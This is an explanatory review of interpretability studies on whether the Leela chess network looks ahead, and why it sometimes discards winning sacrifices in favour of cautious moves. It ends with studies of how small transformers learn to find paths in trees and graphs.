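- Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela got wrong because they would not know which sequence of moves to look for in the network's activations.

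In one example, the black king is in the corner, on h8. White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black has to capture it with a pawn. This opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. The knight move looks bad at first because it gives away a piece. Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set, where the first move and the reply end on the same square in 83% of puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

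### The square of a later move

If Leela works out this line before choosing the knight move, its activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though neither the knight move nor the reply involves that square. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing Leela's activations, one square in one layer at a time, with those from a slightly altered board on which the knight move no longer works.

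Patching the altered square had the largest effect in early layers, and patching the square where the first move ends had the largest effect in late layers. Both results follow from how the network receives its input and computes its output. But in the middle layers, patching the square where the third move ends also had a large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

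The effect was generally much weaker in puzzles where the first move and the reply end on different squares. They end on the same square in 83% of the puzzles, so the averages mostly describe how Leela handles sacrifices.

### How the information reaches the present move

The score of the knight move depends on the final activations at g6 and not on those at h4, so some part of the network must carry the information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

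In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention numbers is the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A random choice would pick that number in only 0.02% of puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to less than 18%. This did much more damage than setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

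This connection is clearly important in some puzzles, but removing it had a smaller effect in most, so the network must often use other connections or not need the information. In puzzles where the first move and the reply end on different squares, removing the other 4,095 numbers did more damage than removing this one.

Other heads seem to help the network work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves, and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could determine what it would attack from there.

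To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination square, except to the square the piece comes from. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is better evidence of look-ahead than the importance of h4 alone, because the heads that mattered were those for the piece that would arrive there later.

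The design of L12H12 also suggested how to read the future move from the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe, which gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

apart from a constant. Here h_y is the activation vector at y, h_1 is the one at the square where the first move ends, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction of where the third move will end.

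The probe reached the 92% accuracy after layer 12. A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe's 15% accuracy on the untrained copy suggests that even this copy contained some information the probe could use.

### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. In most kinds of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect on the first move. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and in one set of puzzles a probe could predict that square only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. The seventh move therefore seems to be near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

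The results depended strongly on the kind of puzzle. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares where the moves end. In the table below, the three letters stand, in order, for the squares where the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move end.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching square C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved, usually by capturing | Strong |
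| ABC | All three moves end on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player's next move ends on the square of the reply, usually by capturing | Weak |

This order held when C was the third or fifth move, and less consistently when it was the seventh. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth and seventh moves back to the first, mostly in the AAC pattern. The network seems to use some of the same components for moves at several distances. Look-ahead explains this more easily than a separate rule for each length of combination.

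But which heads matter depends on the puzzle. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without checkmate. In three-move puzzles with the ABC pattern, no single head had a strong effect. A general look-ahead procedure would not need to distinguish between these cases, so the differences suggest that Leela has several partial mechanisms suited to common tactics.

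### Two candidate lines

To test whether Leela also compares alternatives, as a search must, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B. Leela had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30%, and the following two moves at least 70% each. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required the lines to use different squares. This left 609 of about 4 million puzzles.

Patching the square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, which is unsurprising because the first moves of A and B compete for probability. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect, which is more informative because Leela can't play that move yet. If making the third move look worse makes Leela less likely to play B's first move, Leela probably evaluates the first move partly by what can follow it.

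However, the effects were small, and each group Cruz analysed contained only 36 to 111 puzzles. In at least half of the puzzles, Leela already noticeably favoured one of the two first moves.

Cruz found that L12H12 carried information within each line, but found no sign that it connected the two. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the network's computation into features, then listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the top two moves. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features per list of 100. It fell to 1.6% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move.

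Leela may therefore rate its candidate moves largely in parallel and compare them only at the output, where a higher score for one move lowers the probability of the others. This would be a simple form of search if each score reflected the position its line leads to. Cruz's result for the third move suggests that the scores sometimes partly do. Finding separate features for each move isn't enough to show this, because two unrelated rules of thumb would also use different features.

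### The missing opponent

In chess, the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply. A search that looks three moves ahead rates a first move a as

value(a) = min over replies b of [ max over follow-ups c of value(a, b, c) ]

The formula takes the minimum over replies because the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for the player. A network that searches this way has to account for the replies.

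Although probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations, Cruz found no kind of puzzle in which patching a separate square for the second or fourth move had a significant direct effect. (If a reply ends on the same square as the player's move, patching can't separate the two.)

One explanation is that Leela looks ahead by linking its own moves into a combination, without searching through the opponent's possible replies. This would work well in the selected puzzles, where the replies are mostly forced.

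However, the result doesn't rule out such a search. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a first move, which leave the player with values of 0.9 and 0.6. The move is worth 0.6, because the opponent would choose the second reply. If patching erases that reply, the move's value rises to 0.9, so a network that searches would still choose it. Jenner and colleagues, who found the same lack of effect for the second move, offered this as one possible explanation. A better test would make a reply look stronger than it is and check whether Leela then chooses a different first move. Without such a result, there is no direct evidence that Leela considers how the opponent might resist, as a chess search would.

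### The case for multi-move patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post about the study argued that the network could produce all the original findings without looking ahead. It might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another piece covers the king's escape square, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or when a black bishop on d2 can go back to h6 and block the check, so the sacrifice fails.

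A network that recognised this pattern would need information about whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would remove that information and lower the network's rating of the knight move, as Jenner and colleagues observed. In the commenter's view, the two explanations differ in how the network obtains the information, and patching doesn't reveal this.

The two kinds of network should differ on unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game included a bishop blocking this checkmate. A network that looks ahead could still combine what it learned about bishop moves and blocking checks to calculate that the sacrifice fails. A network that relies on the pattern would play the knight move anyway, which would make the pattern a heuristic shortcut.

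Jenner answered that there is no sharp boundary between looking ahead and recognising patterns. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, or also for its mirror image. It could learn more generally that a pawn doesn't protect a square if capturing there would expose its king. Each step covers more positions, and many such steps lead towards a general algorithm. He guessed that Leela lies somewhere in the middle, and pointed out that the same attention heads work in a wide range of positions. Cruz's finding that some heads work at several distances supports this, although Cruz says the study can't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

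Lin and colleagues describe a failure that fits the pattern account better. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The newer network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would never make this mistake. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the one feature that responds to this pawn had almost the same effect. Such failures are rare, since the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but this one shows that it can score a move by adding up clues without checking the result.

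### A test on composed problems

The commenter later tested Leela on composed chess puzzles, which often have strange positions and unnatural-looking solutions. A network that calculates should do better on them than one that relies on familiar patterns. The commenter started with 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, removed those with unusual rules, checked solutions with Stockfish, and kept only problems with a single winning first move. This left 1,895 problems, of which 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

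Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. The commenter argued that if Leela had found these moves by looking ahead, deeper mates would be harder, but it solved the deeper mates more often. (The depth of a mate counts only the winner's moves, so a mate in two takes three moves by Jenner's count.)

The value head provided a second test, because a network that has found a forced mate should put the probability of a win near 100%. Leela's average was about 40% when it chose the right move and 30% when it didn't. For solved problems, the average fell to about zero when White had far fewer pieces than Black, even though White had a forced win in every problem. Leela apparently evaluated these positions largely by counting material.

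The result for depth is weaker than it looks, because composed problems of different depths also differ in other ways. The commenter suggested that composers put more surprising first moves in short problems, where they have fewer moves to work with. In Lichess puzzles, which come from human games, the trend is the opposite. Lin and colleagues report these results for the newer network without search:

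| Depth of the checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (%) | 99.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 70.7 |

This decline is consistent with limited look-ahead, but pattern recognition could also produce it, because longer combinations have more conditions to learn and each one appears less often in training. A mate in five ends on the ninth move by Jenner's count, which is further ahead than Cruz could detect look-ahead in the older network. The newer network may look further ahead, or it may often recognise how a long mate begins without working out how it ends.

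The commenter's finding that the value head gave low win probabilities is harder to dismiss. Jenner thought these problems were too hard for Leela to understand, and that it often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. That would explain the low win probabilities. His team had tried to exclude lucky guesses by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve.

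Other results from Jenner and colleagues support this reply. In their selected puzzles, patching the third move's square also lowered the value head's estimate of winning, so information about the future move reaches Leela's evaluation there. The commenter had considered a similar filter for the composed problems but expected people to object that it selected positions such networks are bad at. Failures are also hard to interpret because Leela sometimes finds a solution in its middle layers and then discards it.

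### How much of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead?

The two sets of positions favour opposite conclusions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weak network doesn't, and look-ahead is most likely to appear in such puzzles. The commenter chose composed problems designed to be hard to guess, and many may be too difficult for Leela to calculate in one pass.

Jenner and colleagues showed that information tied to a future move can affect Leela's present choice, and they identified some of the attention heads involved. Selected puzzles are enough to show that this mechanism exists. The commenter showed that Leela often picks a winning first move without evaluating the position as won, so a correct move is poor evidence that it has calculated the line. But one unusual set of problems doesn't support the commenter's conclusion that deliberate calculation can't account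 for a substantial part of Leela's skill.

Neither set resembles the positions in an ordinary game. Jenner reported that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and wrote that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions. He thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength, and expected most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns.

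Measuring the contribution would require a different experiment. Researchers could disable the relevant attention connections throughout many complete games and compare the drop in Leela's rating with the drop from disabling an equal number of other connections. This would still measure only the mechanisms found so far, and L12H12 and the heads for individual pieces are unlikely to be the only ones.

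## Can learned preferences override a correct look-ahead?

There is evidence that Leela's network looks ahead, but the look-ahead may not decide its moves. Jenner and colleagues left open how look-ahead combines with simple heuristics. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied this question in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading the network's preferred move after every layer. They found thousands of chess puzzles in which the winning move ranks first at some layer but not in the output. They attribute this to a learned preference for safe play.

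### Adapting the logit lens

The logit lens is easy to apply to most recent transformers, where each layer normalises a copy of the running total and adds its result to the original. To normalise a list of activations, a network subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each one by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Leela normalises the running total itself, twice in every layer:

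h′ = Norm(α h + Attention(h))

h_next = Norm(α h′ + FeedForward(h′))

Here α is a constant of about 2.34, and the feed-forward step processes each square separately.

Skipping the later normalisations would send activations to the output head in the wrong proportions. If one learned scale doubles an activation and another halves the one next to it, their ratio changes fourfold. Activations from layer 5 pass through 18 such rescalings before reaching the head.

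Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass the activations through all the later normalisations but set the later attention and feed-forward outputs to zero. They keep the learned scales and drop the biases. Keeping the normalisation biases changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points. They also avoid lenses that train a small decoder for each layer, because these decoders learn to reproduce the final output and so tend to hide disagreements with it.

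### Playing strength by layer

To check that the intermediate moves are meaningful, the study entered every layer in a tournament as a separate player. Each pair played 400 games, with each layer always choosing its top-ranked move. The ratings below use the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. The full network's layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
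|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until about layer 10, and then rises steeply. Bots built from the layers showed a similar late rise on Lichess.

The network reorders the moves from layer to layer rather than just raising the probability of one. Through the middle layers, the ranking of moves barely correlates with the final ranking, and the probabilities are about equally spread out at every depth. In one puzzle that the network solves, layer 9 gives 49% to a queen check that loses the queen, layer 12 ranks a rook move highest, and the output gives 87.5% to the correct knight sacrifice.

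Late layers therefore reject many bad moves. The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points, which means an expected score of roughly 97% against the layer before it. It is very useful in ordinary games, even if it does harm in particular puzzles.

### A checkmate found and lost

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a "forgotten puzzle" when an intermediate layer finds the solution but the final output does not. In one, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probability of four moves, in percent.

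| Move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 | 0.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

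The winning capture ranks first after every layer from 0 to 13. At layer 12 it pulls far ahead of the other queen capture, which loses. At layer 14, a queen retreat ranks first instead, although every move except the winning capture leaves Black in a lost position.

The early lead can't come from much calculation. After layer 0, the four top-ranked moves are all queen captures, so the network is probably just favouring captures. The jump at layer 12 is more interesting because this layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from later moves back to the first.

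### Selecting the puzzles

As a general measure, the study tested the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network found every move of the solution or gave checkmate. The final output solved 88.6%. Sacrifices appeared in 57% of the forgotten puzzles in this set, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

To study look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues built a larger set from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They used a filter like the one in Jenner's experiments:

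- The principal variation had at least three moves, counting both players' moves.
- A weak network gave the first move a probability below 5%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply more than 70%.

For the forgotten set, the correct first move also had to rank first at an intermediate layer but not in the output. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The comparison set contains 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves. The ratio between these sets doesn't show how often forgetting happens in normal play, because the filter selects positions where the obvious move is wrong.

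In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, 76.9% of the correct moves give check, and 77.9% are captures. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. The filter favours sacrifices, so the comparison of 57% with 26% in the general set is better evidence that sacrifices are especially easy to forget. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

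Four other Leela networks, of different sizes and generations, also forget solutions, but the experiments on the cause used only one network.

### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

The output might be wrong because look-ahead fails in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten set. The correct move still has some probability in the output, so they could measure whether disturbing a future move lowers the correct move's log odds.

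They first patched the square where the third move ends. In the middle and late layers, this square mattered far more than unrelated ones, as it did in solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if the patch had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. It was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. If the square were no more important than a random one, the expected figure would be about 5%.

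Probes could also predict the third move in forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Part of this difference may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

Removing the connection in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the checkmate above, it reduced the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead showed a similar pattern, and the other two had no visible effect.

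These results show that information about the winning line reaches the network's evaluation of the first move, but not yet that the intermediate layers found the move because of it.

### Could the middle layers be guessing?

If the middle layers simply favour checks and captures, the late layers would be overriding moves that were right by luck rather than by calculation. Most solutions in the forgotten set are checks or captures, so the middle layers would often rank the right move first without calculating anything. They would also have several chances to do so, because a puzzle counts as forgotten if just one intermediate layer gets it right.

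This explanation fits the early layers well. It is less convincing for a puzzle in which a rook sacrifice ranked first from layer 4 to layer 13, reached 88% at layer 10, and then fell to 12% in the output. But a stable preference could still come from a rule of thumb, so its persistence doesn't prove that the network looked ahead.

The most direct test is whether the intermediate solution disappears without look-ahead. The study took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, then removed connections and checked whether that move stayed first.

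| Connections removed | Correct move no longer first (%) |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9 |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8 |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8 |
| The look-ahead connections in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4 |
| The strongest other connection in each of those heads | 7.5 |

For a substantial share of the puzzles, look-ahead is necessary to keep the correct move first at layer 13. These particular connections matter more than the controls, which would not be expected if the late ranking came only from a general preference for checks and captures that happened to favor the correct move.

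In more than half of the puzzles, however, the correct move still ranks first with both connections removed. Sandmann and colleagues point out that look-ahead may use other routes in these puzzles. Alternatively, a heuristic may be enough. The evidence therefore supports a mixture of solutions found by look-ahead and correct guesses from heuristics, but doesn't establish the proportions.

### Where the network rejects the move

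In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still has the solution after the last layer's attention step, and the final feed-forward step removes it. That step can't bring in information from other squares, so it must change the ranking using what each square already contains.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chooses. In the checkmate above, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

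But the value head makes these estimates in a new forward pass, with the move already on the board, so the network has one fewer move to work out. In the same puzzle, it gives Black only a 1.4% chance before the move. Across the forgotten set, its estimate averages 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. In solved puzzles, the average before the move is 63.0%.

Since the value head learns from Leela's own games, its estimate should reflect the moves the network is likely to choose:

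value(position) ≈ sum over moves of π(move) · value(position after the move)

In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the solution a probability of 16.9% on average, and the estimated chance of winning after that move is about 75.7%. The solution therefore contributes 0.169 × 75.7 = 12.8 percentage points to the expected chance of winning. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The two heads largely agree before the move, but the probability of the solution and the estimated chance of winning are both too low.

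The 97.0% result shows that trying each move and evaluating the next position would usually correct the choice, but it isn't evidence that the original forward pass had detected the win. The forward pass may still have detected it despite the value head's low estimate before the move, because that estimate is computed from the final activations, after any override.

### Measuring the preference for safety

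To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used evaluation rules from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine. These hand-written rules score features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, they computed how much each legal move would change its score, then averaged the changes using the probabilities at a given layer:

preference for c at layer l = sum over moves of π_l(move) · change in c

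Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king-safety score by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer assigns the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30%, its preference is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10 = −25. If a later layer assigns them 20% and 80%, the preference rises to zero.

In 10,000 positions from games played by computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift is consistent with the moves that replace forgotten solutions, but a stronger player might also shift this way for good reasons. The measure covers only one move ahead, so it can't distinguish needless caution from a correct refusal of a bad attack.

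### Steering against safe play

To test whether the preference causes the errors, the study changed the activations directly. For each feature and layer, it calculated the direction that would most increase the full network's preference for that feature, averaged over all squares and 10,000 ordinary positions. It then added the same vector to every square:

h′ = h + k · s · v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, s is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and k sets the strength. A negative k reduces the preference.

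The best edit, at layer 13 with k = −0.5, reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. This is a large change, half as long as a typical activation vector. To avoid choosing a value that only suited the test puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeatedly selected the strength on a random half of the general set and tested it on the other half. The average solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

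With the edit, the network solved 519 more puzzles in the full general set but failed on 129 that it had previously solved, about 1.5% of the solved puzzles. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate forgotten set, or about 6,200.

As a control, the study applied the same selection procedure to 50 random directions, which did much worse than the best safety directions. Some features unrelated to safety also did better than the random directions, so the effect isn't exclusive to safety features. But when the procedure was run over all features, layers and strengths, it selected a safety feature in all 200 repetitions.

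In the general set, steering recovered solutions to 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the total of 519 gains, these percentages imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved, so roughly 280 of the gains were recovered solutions and nearly 240 were new ones.

The new solutions complicate the interpretation because no layer had found the correct move in those puzzles. The edit could not have restored an earlier answer, so it must have changed how the network weighs moves more generally. A push towards bolder play should help on puzzles whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer, because the correct move is often a sacrifice.

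The experiment is good evidence that excessive caution contributes to the errors, since reducing it corrects most of them. It doesn't show that the final feed-forward step uses this same direction when it rejects a move, or that the steered network would play better in full games, where most sacrifices are mistakes.

### Does training ask for the cautious move?

Leela's policy learns from a search, and the training targets from that search would have strongly favoured the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. The policy's cautious output is therefore unlikely to be what it was trained to produce. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles.

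In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the last layer makes the policy match its training target less closely, raising the loss above its value after layer 13. For example, if the target probability for the queen capture were the average, 0.931, that move would contribute −0.931 · ln(0.306) ≈ 1.10 to the loss after layer 13 and −0.931 · ln(0.058) ≈ 2.65 at the output.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the error to the network rather than its objective. This is right if "objective" means the target for each of these positions. But training minimises the average loss over positions from Leela's own games, which probably never included these puzzles. A preference for safety can lower that average even though it raises the loss on rare winning sacrifices, and in this sense it is a heuristic shortcut.

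### What external search changes

In the full engine, the policy only guides a Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value found below the move, P is the move's probability under the policy, and c controls how much the search explores. A low P delays the search from trying a good move but doesn't exclude the move.

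In the checkmate above, the output gives the winning capture a probability of 5.8%, compared with 37.0%, 24.7% and 13.3% for the top three retreats. If all moves had the same Q, the search would visit these retreats 6, 4 and 2 times before trying the capture. With the probabilities from layer 13, it would try the capture first. Differences in Q would change these numbers. Once the search tries the winning move, the value head usually rates the new position as good, and more visits follow.

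The engine experiments are consistent with this account. With enough search, the engine solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search with the final policy than with the layer-13 policy. On solved puzzles, it needs less search with the final policy.

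## How do transformers find paths in graphs?

Leela's network is hard to interpret partly because nobody can list the procedures a network might use to find a good chess move. Path-finding in small graphs avoids this difficulty because computer scientists know many algorithms for it. A program can also generate millions of graphs and compute the right route through each, so researchers can compare what a network has learned with both the right answers and the known algorithms. Most networks in these studies are small and trained only on path-finding, so the results show what transformers can learn rather than what large models do.

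### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, gave an early and unusually complete account of a transformer that finds paths in trees. They trained a transformer with six layers, each with one attention head, on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input listed a tree's edges in random order, then the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

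A smaller tree shows how it works:

```
1 → 2 → 4 → 6
1 → 3 → 5
```

If the goal is 6, the network has to choose 2 rather than 3 as the first step from the root. The first layer copies each edge's source into the activations at its target. For example, the activations at the token for 6 now also contain the information that the edge came from 4. After this layer, a linear probe could read the whole edge from the target's activations with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before it. The network also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where it will predict the next step.

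Each later layer can then climb one level. Its attention head attends to the edge that ends at the node most recently added to the last position, and adds that edge's source node there. In the example, layer 2 adds node 4 and layer 3 adds node 2, which is the answer because it is a child of the root. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. A six-layer model can cover up to five edges this way.

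They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only contributes the node two edges above the goal, one should be able to replace its output with the output from any other tree that has the same node in that place. The score is

score = (loss after scrubbing − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

If guessing gives a loss of 3, the intact network 0, and the scrubbed network 0.3, the score is 0.9, which means the hypothesis preserves 90% of the network's performance. For paths of up to five edges, the real scores were close to 100%.

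As in the path-star graphs, this is look-ahead but not search, because every node has only one parent.

### When the goal is too deep

When a path in these trees is longer than five edges, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of the path at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the last position holds a path from B to the goal and a register token holds a path from A to B, a later layer can join them and climb several levels at once.

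Probes could decode the stored pieces with an F1 score of about 93%. Replacing the pieces with ones from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little effect at five, but it hurt performance considerably at longer distances. The network therefore uses the stored pieces mainly when simple climbing is not enough.

The last two layers add a cruder rule, which favours the current node's non-leaf children. The two heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target. A child with a child of its own therefore gets a higher score from its outgoing edge, with no reduction from the edge that connects it to the current node, while a leaf gets no increase.

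When the goal is several steps away, a leaf can't lead to it, so the rule never rules out the correct child. But it doesn't help when both children have children of their own. Such forks are less common on long paths, because a 10-edge path uses 11 of the 16 nodes, leaving only five for side branches. The rule is a heuristic shortcut that suits this set of trees, and it would probably do worse on larger trees with many deep branches.

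Brinkmann and colleagues analysed one network, using only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root and had different tokens for a node as source and as target. Later studies suggest that the mechanism isn't limited to that setting. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) found that transformers merge edges in a similar way. For example, to get from node 4 to node 7, one network joined the edges 4–5 and 5–7 and predicted 5. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives explicit weights that let even a one-layer transformer trace a path through a tree from goal to root, provided it outputs each step.

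### Searching from every node at once

Working backwards from the goal is harder in a graph where a node can have several parents. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studied directed graphs without cycles, where paths can branch both forwards and backwards. The network receives the edges, a start node and a goal node, and has to output the next node on a path between them.

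They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one has to explore before the right branch is clear:

L = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest separate path from the start)

If the goal is six steps away and the only other branch ends after two, L is 2, because two steps are enough to rule out that branch.

In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead L is usually 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs did poorly even at L = 5, although its training data included some examples with that lookahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set, in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. After training on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes, a six-layer network was nearly perfect on all their test sets, including the ordinary random graphs.

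To find out how a transformer finds paths, researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then traced which input nodes each important weight depended on, and combined the results into diagrams of the computation. The diagrams indicate that the network keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph. At each layer, it can expand a set by merging it with the set of a node at the first set's edge.

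On a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the first layer can record that 1 leads to 2. The second layer can combine this with the fact that 2 leads to 3. The third can combine the path from 1 to 3 with one from 3 to 5, and the fourth can reach 9. The distance can double with each layer, while Ye and colleagues proved that it can triple for connectivity. Six layers are enough for 32 steps, which is more than the largest lookahead that fitted in the input, 20.

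This is closer to search than climbing a tree is, because the network computes which nodes the alternatives lead to and selects an alternative that leads to the goal. It does this for all nodes in parallel, without a heuristic function to decide what to explore first.

Saparov and colleagues found that the trained networks used this algorithm on almost all of the inputs they analysed, and they did not find it in an untrained network. They acknowledge that a trained network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. The network often merges smaller sets than it could, since it has more layers than it needs and training doesn't reward efficiency. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

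### Larger graphs and larger models

Training on the balanced data worked well for small graphs but became much less reliable as the graphs grew. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points, with 236 million examples per network. The fraction of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs.

They then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Larger networks quickly reached an intermediate stage where they still made many mistakes, but a network's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to get past this stage. The networks had the same difficulty with larger graphs when the edges were expressed as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

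Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale alone won't produce robust search. But their networks were tiny compared with language models, and they acknowledge that much larger models, or a curriculum that starts with easy problems, might do better.

### Learning without easy examples

The balanced training set includes both easy and hard problems, and the easy ones may be essential. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) left them out in *The Depth Ceiling*. They used graphs like those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, with several arms of equal length around a starting node, and trained each model on only one arm length. The model had to give the first step towards the goal without writing any intermediate steps.

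A small transformer learned the task when each arm had three nodes after the start, but failed at four. Adding layers, width or attention heads didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, two much larger language models, reached five. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with worked examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. The team couldn't fine-tune it, so it might get further with training. All these results use a lenient standard: a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

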